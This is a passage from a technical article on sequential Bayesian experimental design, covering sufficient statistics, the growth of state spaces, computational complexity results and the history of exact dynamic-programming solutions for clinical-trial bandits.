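to the log-likelihood, apart from a term that does not involve β. Expanding the square gives products of pairs of coefficients. Every observation therefore contributes a combination of the same functions of β, namely the p coefficients and their p(p + 1)/2 distinct products. The experimenter needs only a running total for each function. With a normal prior, these totals are equivalent to the posterior mean, which has p numbers, and the posterior covariance matrix, which has p(p + 1)/2. A straight line has two coefficients and needs 5 numbers, whereas the history of 50 measurements along it has 100. A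 model with ten coefficients needs 65.

### The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem

Most models have no summary of this kind. The main result on the subject concerns independent observations that all come from the same distribution. It involves exponential families, which are families of distributions whose density or probability function can take the form

f(z | θ) = h(z) exp( η₁(θ)T₁(z) + … + ηᵣ(θ)Tᵣ(z) − A(θ) ).

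The normal, Bernoulli, Poisson and gamma distributions all have this form. Multiplying the densities of n observations adds their exponents, so the posterior depends on the data only through n and r totals, one for each function Tⱼ. Conversely, by the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem, under certain conditions only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose number of components stays fixed as the sample grows. Georges Darmois published a version in French in 1935. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), this was about a year before the versions by Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman.

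This restriction arises because the posterior depends on the data through the sum of the terms log f(zᵢ | θ), each of which is a function of θ. In an exponential family, all these terms are combinations of the same few functions. In other families, new observations keep adding functions that are not combinations of the earlier ones, so describing the sum takes more and more numbers. An example is Student's t distribution, a common model for measurements with occasional large errors. With centre μ and ν degrees of freedom, an observation z contributes −½(ν + 1) log(1 + (z − μ)²/ν), a curve in μ with its peak at z. Curves with different peaks do not combine into one of the same shape. An experimenter who replaces normal noise with t noise can therefore no longer describe the posterior for the mean with two numbers.

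Changing the likelihood can sometimes restore a short summary of the data. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022) identifies power-law distributions that have a fixed number of sufficient statistics under some alternative likelihoods popular in robust estimation. But Bayes' rule uses the ordinary likelihood, so these statistics do not shorten the information state in the recursion.

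The theorem requires that the set of possible outcomes not depend on θ. If observations are uniform between 0 and θ, the largest one is sufficient for samples of any size, although the family is not exponential. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* notes that Jeffreys stated the theorem without this condition, and that his own discussion of the uniform distribution shows why it is necessary.

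The theorem also needs a smoothness condition. Without one, a single number would always be enough, because you can combine several numbers into one by interleaving their digits. This trick doesn't help dynamic programming, since it merges no histories. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) records that Pitman and Koopman assumed a density differentiable in both the outcome and the parameter. Hipp's *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families* (1974) places the condition on the summary instead. It considers distributions with positive density along the whole real line and summaries that reduce two or more observations to one number. If small changes in the data change this number by at most a proportionate amount, it is sufficient only when the family is exponential.

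Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proves a counterpart for outcomes that can be listed, such as whole numbers, if every outcome is possible under every θ. If the family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of samples within which no sufficient statistic can give two samples the same value unless one is a reordering of the other. When the list of outcomes is finite, however, the family is always exponential and the number of times each outcome has occurred is sufficient, the simplest case being counts of successes and failures.

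When an experimenter varies the design, the observations come from different distributions, a case the classical theorem does not cover. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, an online essay, extends the theorem to independent continuous observations with different distributions. A summary with D components can exist only if all but at most D of the observations have the exponential form with the same functions ηⱼ(θ). In a long experiment, a short summary therefore requires almost all the designs to share one short list of functions of θ, as they do in linear regression, even if the outcomes under each design already have the exponential form.

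### Logistic regression, Gaussian processes and nonlinear models

Logistic regression is a standard model for how the chance of success depends on a dose or on a patient's characteristics. At a design x, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−x·β)). An outcome z, equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, contributes

z (x·β) − log(1 + e^(x·β))

to the log-likelihood. The first term is a combination of the p coefficients, so p running totals can replace all the individual outcomes. The second term is a new function of β for every new x, so the designs must stay in the state. Consider a dose-response curve with two coefficients. After 50 patients have received 50 different doses, the state has 52 numbers, compared with 100 in the history. If the doctors use only five dose levels, the state never needs more than seven numbers, which are the two totals and the number of patients at each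 level.

Sokolova and colleagues run into this problem when they extend their two-treatment trials to account for patients' characteristics. They replace the exact posterior with a normal approximation. Its mean absolute error is below 0.01 in the cases they can check against exact calculations.

The information state of a Gaussian process grows with each run of the simulator, even though the process is conjugate. After n runs, the posterior is another Gaussian process, and Bect and colleagues give formulas for its mean and covariance. The mean at any point is a weighted sum of the n outcomes, and the engineer finds the weights by solving n linear equations that involve all n points. Each new run adds an equation, and in general none of the old ones can be dropped. The engineer could fix the size of the state by considering only a grid of 1,000 candidate points, but the posterior mean and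 covariance on that grid contain 501,500 numbers, compared with 200 for the complete history of 50 runs.

In many physical models, the outcome is a prediction G(θ, x) plus normal noise. Huan and Marzouk study a search for a contaminant's source, where the predicted concentration depends nonlinearly on the source's position. Expanding the squared error in the log-likelihood gives terms in G(θ, x) and its square, as in linear regression. But unless G can be written for every x as a weighted sum of functions of θ from one fixed list, measuring at a new place adds new functions of θ to the log-likelihood, even though the noise is normal.

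Huan and Marzouk describe the belief state as infinite-dimensional in principle for continuous unknowns without a convenient family of posteriors. However, an experimenter can only reach posteriors that come from a history, so after n observations the reachable posteriors form a set of at most n(d + 1) dimensions. Using the posterior as the state therefore never makes the problem larger, but for many models it doesn't make it much smaller either.

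Even an experiment with few decisions can have an enormous state. In *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, Higbee (2026) considers an official who already has one wave of data, designs a second wave and then chooses a policy, such as a subsidy for school attendance. The official makes only two choices, but the second may depend on every treatment and outcome in the data, so the official would have to choose a policy for every data set that the second wave could produce.

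Huan and Marzouk list four ways to represent the posterior for computation: the prior together with the full history, the parameters of a distribution family that contains every posterior, a series expansion of the unknown quantity, or values on a grid. The prior and history always determine the posterior exactly, but the history grows with each experiment. Parameters are exact and compact in the special cases above. A truncated series or a grid has a fixed size, but it usually only approximates the posterior when the unknown is continuous.

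### A finite set of hypotheses

If θ has only K possible values, the posterior consists of K probabilities that add up to 1, so K − 1 numbers describe it at every step, whatever the likelihood. The dimension of the state therefore does not grow, but the number of different posteriors that an experimenter might reach usually grows.

Suppose a shipment is equally likely to be contaminated or clean. A test detects contamination 90% of the time and correctly clears a clean shipment 80% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. After i positive and j negative results, the odds are 4.5ⁱ/8ʲ, and each pair (i, j) gives a different value. With up to 100 tests, there are 5,151 possible posterior probabilities. If the test were 90% accurate for both contaminated and clean shipments, a positive and a negative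 result would cancel, so the odds would depend only on i − j, which has 201 possible values.

The number of possible posteriors need not grow if the answers contain no errors. In the box game, every posterior corresponds to one of ten rows of consecutive boxes, so a longer game cannot produce any more. A measurement with a continuous outcome can lead to infinitely many posteriors after a single observation. The experimenter cannot list them, although Rₙ is still a function of only K − 1 variables. This is most useful when K is small. With a thousand hypotheses, the posterior has 999 coordinates, and a short history may be the more compact state.

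### Counting the states of Bernoulli arms

For Bernoulli arms with independent observations, it is easy to count exactly how much a sufficient statistic saves. Hardwick and colleagues use the numbers of successes and failures on each of k arms as the state. After at most n observations, this is a list of 2k whole numbers whose sum is at most n, and the number of such lists is

C(n + 2k, 2k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To see why, add one more number to the list for the observations not yet made, so that the sum is exactly n. Then draw n dots in a row and insert 2k bars to separate them into 2k + 1 groups. Each state corresponds to one choice of positions for the bars among the n + 2k symbols.

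Without the counts, the experimenter would have to distinguish all ordered histories. Each observation adds one of 2k combinations of arm and outcome, so there are (2k)ⁿ histories of length n. The table compares the number of count states with the number of histories for n = 100.

| Arms | Count states, up to 100 observations | Ordered histories of length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,598,126 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
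| 3 | about 1.7 billion | about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²² | about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰ |

The saving comes entirely from merging histories that contain the same results in a different order. With two arms and four patients, 256 ordered histories reduce to 35 sets of counts. After a hundred patients, if each arm has had 25 successes and 25 failures, about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ histories lead to that state. They differ in the order of successes and failures on an arm or in how the doctors alternated between the arms. Neither difference affects the posterior, because the model assumes that each treatment's success rate stays constant during the trial. If the rates could drift, a recent success would be better evidence than an old one, and the doctors could no longer ignore the order.

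For a fixed number of arms k, the number of states grows roughly as n²ᵏ/(2k)!, where n is the number of patients. With two arms, going from 100 to 200 patients raises the number of states about fifteenfold, from 4.6 million to 70 million, but squares the number of ordered histories. This slower growth makes exact calculations possible for trials of a realistic size.

The number of arms is a more serious limit, because each additional arm adds two counts to the state. Additional kinds of outcome also add counts. Hardwick and colleagues give the example of a trial with two treatments in which some results are missing because patients die of unrelated causes. The state then has six counts, for the successes, failures and missing results on each treatment, so a trial with 100 patients has the same 1.7 billion states as one with three treatments and no missing results. If results are equally likely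 to be missing on both treatments, the state needs only a single total for the missing ones, and the number of states falls to about 97 million. With ten arms and two possible outcomes there are twenty counts, and the recursion would have to calculate about 3 × 10²² values for a trial of only 100 patients, even after merging histories that differ only in order.

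## Why exact solution is out of reach for most problems

These counts are large even though Bernoulli arms are an easy case, with only two outcomes and a few multiplications per value. Most experiments offer more designs and more outcomes, their posteriors cannot be reduced to counts of outcomes, and computing a single value can take a long calculation.

### A tree with 200 branches at every step

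Suppose a chemist can run a reaction at 20 temperatures and records the yield on a scale with 10 levels. Each run has 200 possible combinations of temperature and yield, so there are 200ᴺ histories of N runs. The simplest form of the recursion computes a terminal risk for each one. If the order of the runs does not affect the posterior, the chemist can merge histories that differ only in order, which leaves C(N + 199, N) cases. The table gives both counts and the time a computer would need at a billion cases per second.

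| Runs N | Ordered histories | Time | Merged histories | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 million | 0.008 seconds | 1.4 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 5 minutes | 2.8 billion | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 3 million years | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 year |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ years | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹¹ years |

Merging helps a great deal at N = 10, but exact solution still becomes infeasible as N grows. Faster hardware doesn't prevent this either. Without merging, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only one more run in the same time.

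The chemist's 20 temperatures and 10 yield levels are already a simplification. In the simulator problem, both the designs and the outcomes are continuous, and Bect and colleagues expect any direct numerical solution to fail beyond a few steps. With ten values for each of three operating conditions, the engineer has 1,000 candidate designs. With ten outcome levels as well, the tree has 10,000 branches per run and 10¹² histories after three runs. A single step can also make the tree enormous. If the second wave in Higbee's policy problem has 100 pupils who each graduate or do not, it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible results.

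An experimenter can prune the tree to a scenario tree by keeping only a sample of the outcomes at each step. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, report a rule of thumb that this works for up to about ten experiments. Even ten experiments require a very thin tree. With eight branches per step, such as four designs with two sampled outcomes each, there are about a billion histories after ten steps. The resulting policy is optimal for the thin tree but not for the original experiment.

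### A table with thirty coordinates

When the information state has a fixed number of coordinates, the experimenter can put a grid over its possible values and compute Rₙ at the grid points instead of at every history. The work then grows only in proportion to N, because each step needs one table. But the size of each table grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With ten points per coordinate and 30 coordinates, a table has 10³⁰ cells, and using 20 points per coordinate would multiply that number by about a billion.

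Even a small problem can exceed thirty coordinates. A linear regression with seven coefficients has a state of 35 numbers, and the engineer's history in the simulator problem passes 30 numbers after eight runs. Agrell and Dahl's rule of thumb limits dynamic programming to about ten dimensions, which corresponds to 10¹⁰ cells with ten points per dimension. A straight-line regression, which has a five-number state, is well within that limit.

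An information state of fixed size can still be too large for an exact solution. Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, choose inputs to a noisy system to learn how it behaves. Their information state consists of the system's current condition and the posterior mean and covariance of the model's weights. With 100 weights, the mean and a full covariance matrix contain 5,150 distinct numbers. They formulate the exact problem on this state, but then plan only a limited number of steps ahead and replan after every observation.

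When the state is continuous, a grid gives only an approximate solution, even if it is small enough to compute. The next posterior usually falls between grid points, so the experimenter has to interpolate its value, and backward induction carries each interpolation error into the values for all earlier steps.

### Averages inside averages

Random simulation avoids the curse of dimensionality when estimating a single average, because the standard error of an average of n independent draws falls in proportion to 1/√n however many variables each draw involves. This argument does not carry over to the recursion, where the averages are nested, so each value being averaged depends on further averages at the next stage.

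In an experiment with two observations, the score of the first design x₁ is E₀[ min over x₂ of E₁[ R₂ ] ]. To estimate it, the experimenter draws a possible first outcome, then draws many second outcomes for each candidate x₂, averages the terminal risks, and keeps the lowest average. The experimenter must repeat this for many first outcomes. The inner averages contain random errors, and taking the minimum favours designs whose errors are negative. If two designs have the same true score and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s, the lower estimate is on average 0.56s too low. Drawing more first outcomes doesn't remove this bias, so the experimenter needs more second outcomes for every first outcome.

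Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) derived how fast nested Monte Carlo estimates converge in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*. Let D be the number of averages nested inside the outermost one, and suppose the experimenter uses M draws at each level. Each draw above the innermost level requires M draws at the next, so the total is n = M^(D+1). The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, or n^(−1/(D+1)).

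Simulating N experiments requires N nested averages over outcomes and usually, inside them, one more over the posterior to compute the terminal risk. So D = N, and the mean squared error falls as n^(−1/(N+1)). Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022) cite this rate in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that planning methods relying on such estimates are intractable.

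A better division of the draws improves the convergence rate if the function applied to each inner average is smooth, because the inner errors then mostly cancel and leave a bias proportional to 1/M instead of 1/√M. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives the best allocation as M² draws at the outermost level and M at each of the others. The total is then n = M^(D+2), and the mean squared error falls as 1/M², or n^(−2/(D+2)). The recursion does not always meet the smoothness condition, because it takes a minimum over designs, which has a kink wherever two designs tie.

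To halve the typical error, the experimenter has to reduce the mean squared error to a quarter of its current value. The table shows how many times more draws this takes.

| Levels of nesting D | Equal draws at every level | Best allocation, smooth case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 10 | about 4.2 million | 4,096 |

These factors apply to each improvement, and the starting amount of computation is already large. With five levels of nesting, taking 100 draws at every level requires 10¹² draws for one sequence of designs. Comparing 20 designs at each of five steps multiplies this by up to 3.2 million.

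The rates apply to one way of estimating the value, and other estimators may do better. Rainforth and colleagues rewrite certain nested averages as single ones and use this in a new estimator for discrete Bayesian design problems. Evaluating a fixed policy is also much easier than finding the best one. A fixed policy leaves no minimum to take between the averages, so the experimenter can simulate n whole experiments and average the final losses, with a standard error that falls as 1/√n.

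### The cost of a single value

So far each case in the tree has counted as one operation. In practice, the experimenter must update the posterior, search for the best design and, at the last step, compute the terminal risk. Blau and colleagues point out that computing a posterior generally takes a lot of computation. A Gaussian process needs much less, about 42,000 multiplications to solve the equations for 50 runs, but even a calculation that takes a fraction of a second adds up to a long time when the tree requires it billions of times.

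Computing the terminal risk can take much longer. Agrell and Dahl give 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² as a typical range for failure probabilities in structural engineering. Simple simulation needs about a million draws of the operating conditions to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of a tenth of its value. To find the posterior variance, the engineer has to repeat this for many functions f drawn from the posterior. With 1,000 functions, that takes a billion evaluations for one end point of the tree. Agrell and Dahl develop a more efficient sampling method but still look only one step ahead.

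Continuous designs add another search at every node. The solver can't score every possible design, as it could with a list of 20 temperatures, so it has to try a series of points, and scoring each one requires solving the rest of the problem from there. If every search tries 50 points, five steps require 50⁵, or about 300 million, sequences of designs, and the possible outcomes multiply that number further. The score may also have several local minima, and a search that only moves downhill can end in the wrong one.

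### Efficient computation and hidden states

A problem with a large tree can still be easy to solve. In Chernoff's problem with two known success rates, the tree of histories is just as large as in other two-armed bandits, yet the greedy policy is optimal and takes almost no computation. To show that no such shortcut exists in general, computer scientists compare the difficulty of whole classes of problems.

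Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems with an efficient method. NP contains those for which a proposed solution is easy to check, such as whether a salesman can visit a list of cities within a given distance. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, which includes all of NP. A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient method, and they are at least as confident about PSPACE-hard ones.

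*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies systems that move at random between a listed set of states, with probabilities that depend on the decision maker's actions. Dynamic programming finds the optimal policy for a fixed number of steps in polynomial time if the decision maker always sees the current state, but the problem is PSPACE-complete if they see only observations that depend on the state.

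An experiment is a system with a hidden state, the unknown θ. The recursion replaces it with a visible state, either the posterior or the history. Dynamic programming is then efficient relative to the number of posteriors or histories, but this number can be exponentially larger than the length of the experiment's description. The chemist's prior, 20 temperatures and 10 yield levels can be described on a page, but the table for ten runs has 10¹⁶ entries.

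Memory is less of an obstacle than time. The experimenter can evaluate the tree one branch at a time, keeping only the current history and the best score so far at each level, and discard each branch after computing its value. This needs little memory if each calculation needs little, but the experimenter still has to visit every branch.

The PSPACE result covers systems whose hidden state can change from step to step. In sequential experimental design θ stays fixed, and a special case of a hard problem can be easy, so the result doesn't by itself show that designing experiments is hard.

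The general problem is hard partly because the optimal policy may be too long to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* therefore considers only policies with a short description. Finding the best of them is complete for NP^PP, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Even computing the expected reward of a given short policy is complete for PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables satisfy it. Checking the assignments one by one takes exponential time, and finding a single one that works doesn't answer the question.

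### Tests for a fixed unknown

The box game can be generalised to let the player ask arbitrary yes-or-no questions. The player has K equally likely items and a list of tests, each with a known answer for every item, and wants to identify the unknown item using the fewest tests on average. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is hard even though the unknown item is fixed and the tests never make errors.

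The box game stays easy with 100 boxes because its questions can leave only 5,050 possible rows of consecutive boxes. If the questions can pick out any set of boxes, up to 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 sets can remain. The theorem makes it very unlikely that any method could avoid exponential growth in every such problem. It is about minimizing the average number of tests needed for certainty, so it doesn't directly cover problems with a fixed budget and an expected loss at the end.

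Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, study problems with noisy tests and a budget. One of their models is naive Bayes, in which test results are independent of one another given a hidden class, such as a patient's disease. The expected utility of the best decision after observing a given set of tests is the terminal risk of a batch design with the sign reversed. Computing it exactly in this model is #P-complete. The complexity class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Even evaluating a single batch design can therefore be intractable.

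Different tests rarely lead to the same posterior, so the number of cases to solve can double with each added test. If a doctor repeats one test 30 times, the posterior depends only on the number of positive results, which gives 31 cases. If the 30 tests have different error rates, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of results, and each can have its own posterior and best treatment.

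Krause and Guestrin also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can approximate this expected utility to within any factor. The theorem rules out a guarantee on the relative error, which matters when the true value is extremely small, but simulation can still make the absolute error small in naive Bayes models. The posterior in these models is easy to compute for any particular set of results, so the doctor can simulate patients and their results, find the best treatment for each, and average the utilities. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 simulated patients give a standard error of at most 0.005.

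Choosing the tests is harder still. For naive Bayes models, finding the best batch and finding the best sequential policy are both PP-hard. For polytrees, which are loop-free networks of dependent variables, deciding whether some batch reaches a given value is NP^PP-complete, and computing an optimal sequential policy is NP^PP-hard. Computing a posterior from given observations is easy in both kinds of network, so the hardness must come from averaging over results and choosing what to observe.

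A small change in the model can make an exact solution much harder to compute. Krause and Guestrin give a polynomial-time method for variables that form a single chain, such as the hourly temperatures at one sensor. With two sensors whose temperatures depend on each other, choosing the best batch of readings is already NP^PP-complete.

### The best coin on a limited budget

In the problem closest to a clinical trial with a terminal decision, a player has n independent coins with known priors for their chances of heads, and a budget for flipping them. Heads earn nothing during the experiment. At the end, the player chooses one coin and wants its chance of heads to be as high as possible. Madani, Lizotte and Greiner prove in *Active Model Selection* (2012, first appeared in 2004) that choosing the first flip optimally is NP-hard if flips of different coins can have different costs.

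They start from the knapsack problem. A hiker has a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and wants the most valuable selection that does not exceed a weight limit. This is a standard NP-hard problem. The proof turns it into a coins problem in which every coin is either perfect, and always lands heads, or useless, and always lands tails. One version of the construction works as follows:

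1. Make a coin for each item. Flipping it costs the item's weight, and the total budget is the hiker's weight limit.
2. Give the coin for an item of value v a probability v/M of being perfect, where M is a number larger than the square of the total value of all items.
3. Add a spare coin that is perfect with probability 1/2 but costs more than the whole budget to flip.

A single flip shows whether a coin is perfect, and finding a perfect coin ends the search. If every flip comes up tails, the best choice is the spare coin. The player ends up with a useless coin only if the spare coin and all the flipped coins are useless, which has probability ½ × (1 − v₁/M) × (1 − v₂/M) × …, with one factor for each flipped coin. Because M is large, this product is almost exactly ½ × (1 − V/M), where V is the total value of the corresponding items, and the difference is too small to change which selection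 is best. The player should therefore flip exactly the coins that correspond to the items in the best knapsack. An efficient method for choosing the first flip would identify one of these items, and applying it again after each tail would identify the others.

The same conflict appears with larger probabilities. Suppose the budget is 10, coin A costs 6 and is perfect with probability 0.4, and coins B and C cost 5 each and are perfect with probability 0.3. Flipping A leaves too little money for another flip, so the player ends with a perfect coin with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Flipping B and C gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.755, so a player who begins with the most promising coin chooses wrongly.

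This kind of hardness depends on the size of the numbers. If the weights in a knapsack problem are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it quickly, in time proportional to the number of items times the weight limit. The proof therefore relies on costs with many digits and does not apply when every flip costs the same, as in a trial where each patient counts as one observation. Madani and colleagues left that case open.

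Suppose a player has one flip left before choosing the coin with the highest mean probability of heads. Coin A has a uniform prior, and coin B has a beta prior with parameters 5 and 3, so its mean is 5/8. The player should flip A, because heads would raise its mean to 2/3 and change the final choice. Flipping B could not change the choice, since its mean stays above 1/2 even after tails. Now add coin C, whose beta prior has parameters 17 and 9 and whose mean is about 0.654. Heads on either A or B would raise that coin's mean to 2/3, just enough to beat C, but B is more likely to land heads, so the player should now flip B. Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B, so no score that depends on one coin alone can always identify the best flip.

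Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, knew of no exact algorithm for the equal-cost problem that runs in time polynomial in the total number of states of the separate arms. With 50 Bernoulli arms and 100 observations, each arm has 5,151 possible pairs of success and failure counts, so the total is about 258,000. The number of joint states is C(200, 100), or about 9 × 10⁵⁸.

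A policy guaranteed to earn a certain fraction of the best possible expected reward is much easier to find than an optimal one. Guha plans for each arm separately and limits only the average number of observations and the average number of arms chosen at the end. This relaxed problem is a linear program whose size grows with the number of separate states, here 258,000. The experimenter then follows the plans one arm at a time, starting with those that have the highest expected reward for their share of the budget. The expected reward is at least 43% of the optimum. For a different algorithm, the guarantee approaches 63% if rewards are bounded and the attainable reward isn't too small for the budget and the number of arms.

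These guarantees are most useful when good arms are rare. With uniform priors, a coin chosen without any flips already has an expected chance of heads of 0.5. If the optimal policy achieves 0.9, a guarantee of 43% ensures only 0.39, which is below the 0.5 available without experimenting. The guarantee also does little to limit regret, the gap between the chosen coin and the best one, because a policy can earn nearly the optimal reward and still have many times the optimal regret.

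### When approximation fails too

Some problems are hard even to approximate. In active search, an experimenter has a fixed number of tests to find as many targets as possible in a large pool of items, such as effective drugs among many molecules. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal expected number of targets. The proof sketch in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) uses a family of artificial pools, each with a large group of targets. A small secret set of items encodes the location of this group, and there are very few targets anywhere else.

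An experimenter with unlimited computing time can work out from the prior which items form the secret set, test them and go straight to the treasure. A polynomial-time policy can compute only a limited number of probabilities, so it is extremely unlikely to find any information about the secret set, and without that information it has almost no chance of finding the treasure.

Unlike the NP-hardness results, this theorem assumes limited access to the prior. The policy can obtain only the probability that a particular item is a target, conditional on fewer test results than the budget allows. An experimenter who can read the formula for the prior might recognise the secret set immediately, so the theorem does not apply to methods that exploit the formula.

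Within this model, the result also holds for other versions of the problem. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) extends it to several classes of targets, where further finds in the same class are worth less. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) adds a cheaper test that is normally less accurate. Even a perfectly accurate cheap test doesn't help in the worst case, because running k cheap tests for every expensive one multiplies the effective budget by at most k + 1. That is too little to find the secret set unless k is exponentially large.

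### Worst cases and small cases

All these theorems concern worst cases. They show that no efficient method handles every problem of a given kind, but a particular experiment may be easy. Molecules with similar structures often have similar effects, so test results usually provide some guidance about where to look next. The pools with secret sets prevent this. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* therefore still aims for efficient policies that perform well in practice.

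The theorems also describe how the work grows with some part of the problem, which in the coin problem is the number of coins. Madani and colleagues note that for a fixed number of coins, ordinary dynamic programming takes time polynomial in the budget. This agrees with the count of states for Bernoulli arms.

Even polynomial growth can be too fast for exact solution. The chemist's count of merged histories, C(N + 199, N), is also a polynomial in N, but its degree is 199, and ten runs already take a year of computing. For k Bernoulli arms, the degree is 2k, so making a long trial ten times longer multiplies the number of states by about 10,000 with two arms, a million with three and 10²⁰ with ten.

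## How far exact computation has been pushed

With only two or three Bernoulli arms, the number of states grows slowly enough that researchers have used plain backward induction on the counts of successes and failures to solve trials with hundreds or even thousands of patients exactly. Apart from faster computers, most of the progress since the 1960s has come from storing fewer numbers.

### A loop over the counts

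Hardwick and colleagues wrote their program for three treatments. A state consists of six counts, s₁, f₁, s₂, f₂, s₃ and f₃, for the successes and failures on each treatment. V is the expected final loss from a state if the doctors make every later choice optimally. For a trial with n patients, the program works as follows:

1. For every state with n results, set V to the final loss.
2. For m = n − 1, n − 2, …, 0, go through all states with m results. Five nested loops run over s₃, f₃, s₂, f₂ and s₁, and f₁ is whatever is left of m.
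3. At each state, compute pᵢ V(one more success on i) + (1 − pᵢ) V(one more failure on i) for each treatment i, where pᵢ is the posterior mean of its success rate. Store the smallest result as V and record the treatment that gave it.

The final loss might be the number of failures, as in the bandit problem, or the expected squared error of an estimate. The loops are the same in both cases, so an estimation problem takes about as long to solve as a bandit problem of the same size.

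The five inner loops visit about m⁵/120 states at stage m, or about n⁶/720 over the whole trial. The work at each state doesn't depend on n, so the running time also grows as n⁶. Increasing the trial from 100 to 200 patients raises the number of states from 1.7 billion to 99 billion. With two arms there are three inner loops, so the time grows as n⁴.

### Fitting the table into memory

For 100 patients, Hardwick and colleagues need only 97 million numbers, whereas an array with an entry for every combination of six counts from 0 to 100 would hold about 10¹².

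Most of the saving comes from overwriting. The values for m results depend only on those for m + 1 results, so the program can discard the values for all stages after m + 1. It also leaves f₁ out of the array's index, since m and the other five counts determine it. Each new value then replaces the value from stage m + 1 that had the same five counts. This is safe if all five loops count upwards, because no other state at stage m then still needs the old value. The calculation for each state reads the old value in its own place, which is for one more failure on treatment 1, and five old values from places where one of the counts is higher by one, which the loops have not yet reached.

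The limit on the sum of the counts allows the program to save further memory. The possible states fill only one corner of the five-dimensional array, about 1/120 of it, so the program can store just that corner as a single row of numbers. Finding a state's position in the row requires evaluating a fifth-degree polynomial. When Stout and Hardwick did this every time the program used the array, the computation for a 50-patient trial took 689 seconds, up from 15. They then split the polynomial into a sum with one term for each loop, so that the program recalculated the complicated terms only when an outer loop advanced, which reduced the time to 13 seconds.

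The table shows the largest three-arm trial each version could solve within 18 hours on one processor with 1 GB of memory.

| Version | Largest n | Limited by | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full array | 27 | memory | 193 |
| Overwriting | 54 | memory | 193 |
| Overwriting, corner only | 100 | time | 282 |
| The same, with the polynomial split by loop | 135 | time | 419 |

The program can't overwrite the recorded choices, because the doctors need all of them to run the trial. For 100 patients there are 1.6 billion choices. Hardwick and colleagues write them to disk in the order they are calculated, so the choices take up no working memory. An experimenter who only wants the Bayes risk, perhaps to judge a simpler design, doesn't need to store them.

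Several processors can share the work within a stage because no state depends on another at the same stage, but they must all finish one stage before starting the next. In the first parallel version, each processor took a range of values of s₃. The number of states with a given s₃ grows as (m − s₃)⁴, so a single small value of s₃ can contain a lot of work that this version couldn't divide. A later version split the row of states into equal pieces, even when this divided states with the same s₃ between processors. For 100 patients on 32 processors, this raised efficiency from 48% to 81% of what a perfect division of the work would achieve.

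Memory remained the tighter limit. Stout and Hardwick's computation for a three-arm trial with 200 patients took nearly three hours on 16 processors but only 33 minutes on 32. Doubling the processors made the program five times faster because the 16 processors had too little combined memory and had to keep moving data to and from disk. With 1 GB per processor, a trial with 300 patients would have needed 173 processors.

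### Records from 1964 to 2019

In 1964 Steck programmed a two-armed bandit on a UNIVAC 1105 with 54 kB of memory and listed the optimal choices for a trial of 25 observations, which has 23,751 states. Steck's problem differed slightly from the one here because each success counted 5% less than a success one step earlier.

Around 1987, Berry and Eick solved the problem for 200 patients on a Cray 2 supercomputer. In the same year, Kulkarni and Kulkarni called the computation impractical for 50 or more patients. Hardwick reached 320 patients in 1991 with a parallel program on an IBM 3090, and by 1999 Hardwick and Stout had improved the algorithms enough for an ordinary workstation to handle more than 400.

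*BinaryBandit* (Jacko, 2019) describes a program that applies the same kinds of savings to two arms on a desktop computer. For 999 patients, an array indexed by the stage and all four counts would take 7.1 petabytes. Leaving out the stage reduces this to 7.3 terabytes, storing only the possible states to 312 GB, and overwriting values that are no longer needed to 1.2 GB. Storing each value in 32 bits instead of 64 halves the remaining memory and, by Jacko's estimate, still leaves at least four correct digits.

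| Published | Work | Arms | Patients | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Steck | 2 | 25 | UNIVAC 1105 |
| 1991 | Hardwick | 2 | 320 | IBM 3090, parallel |
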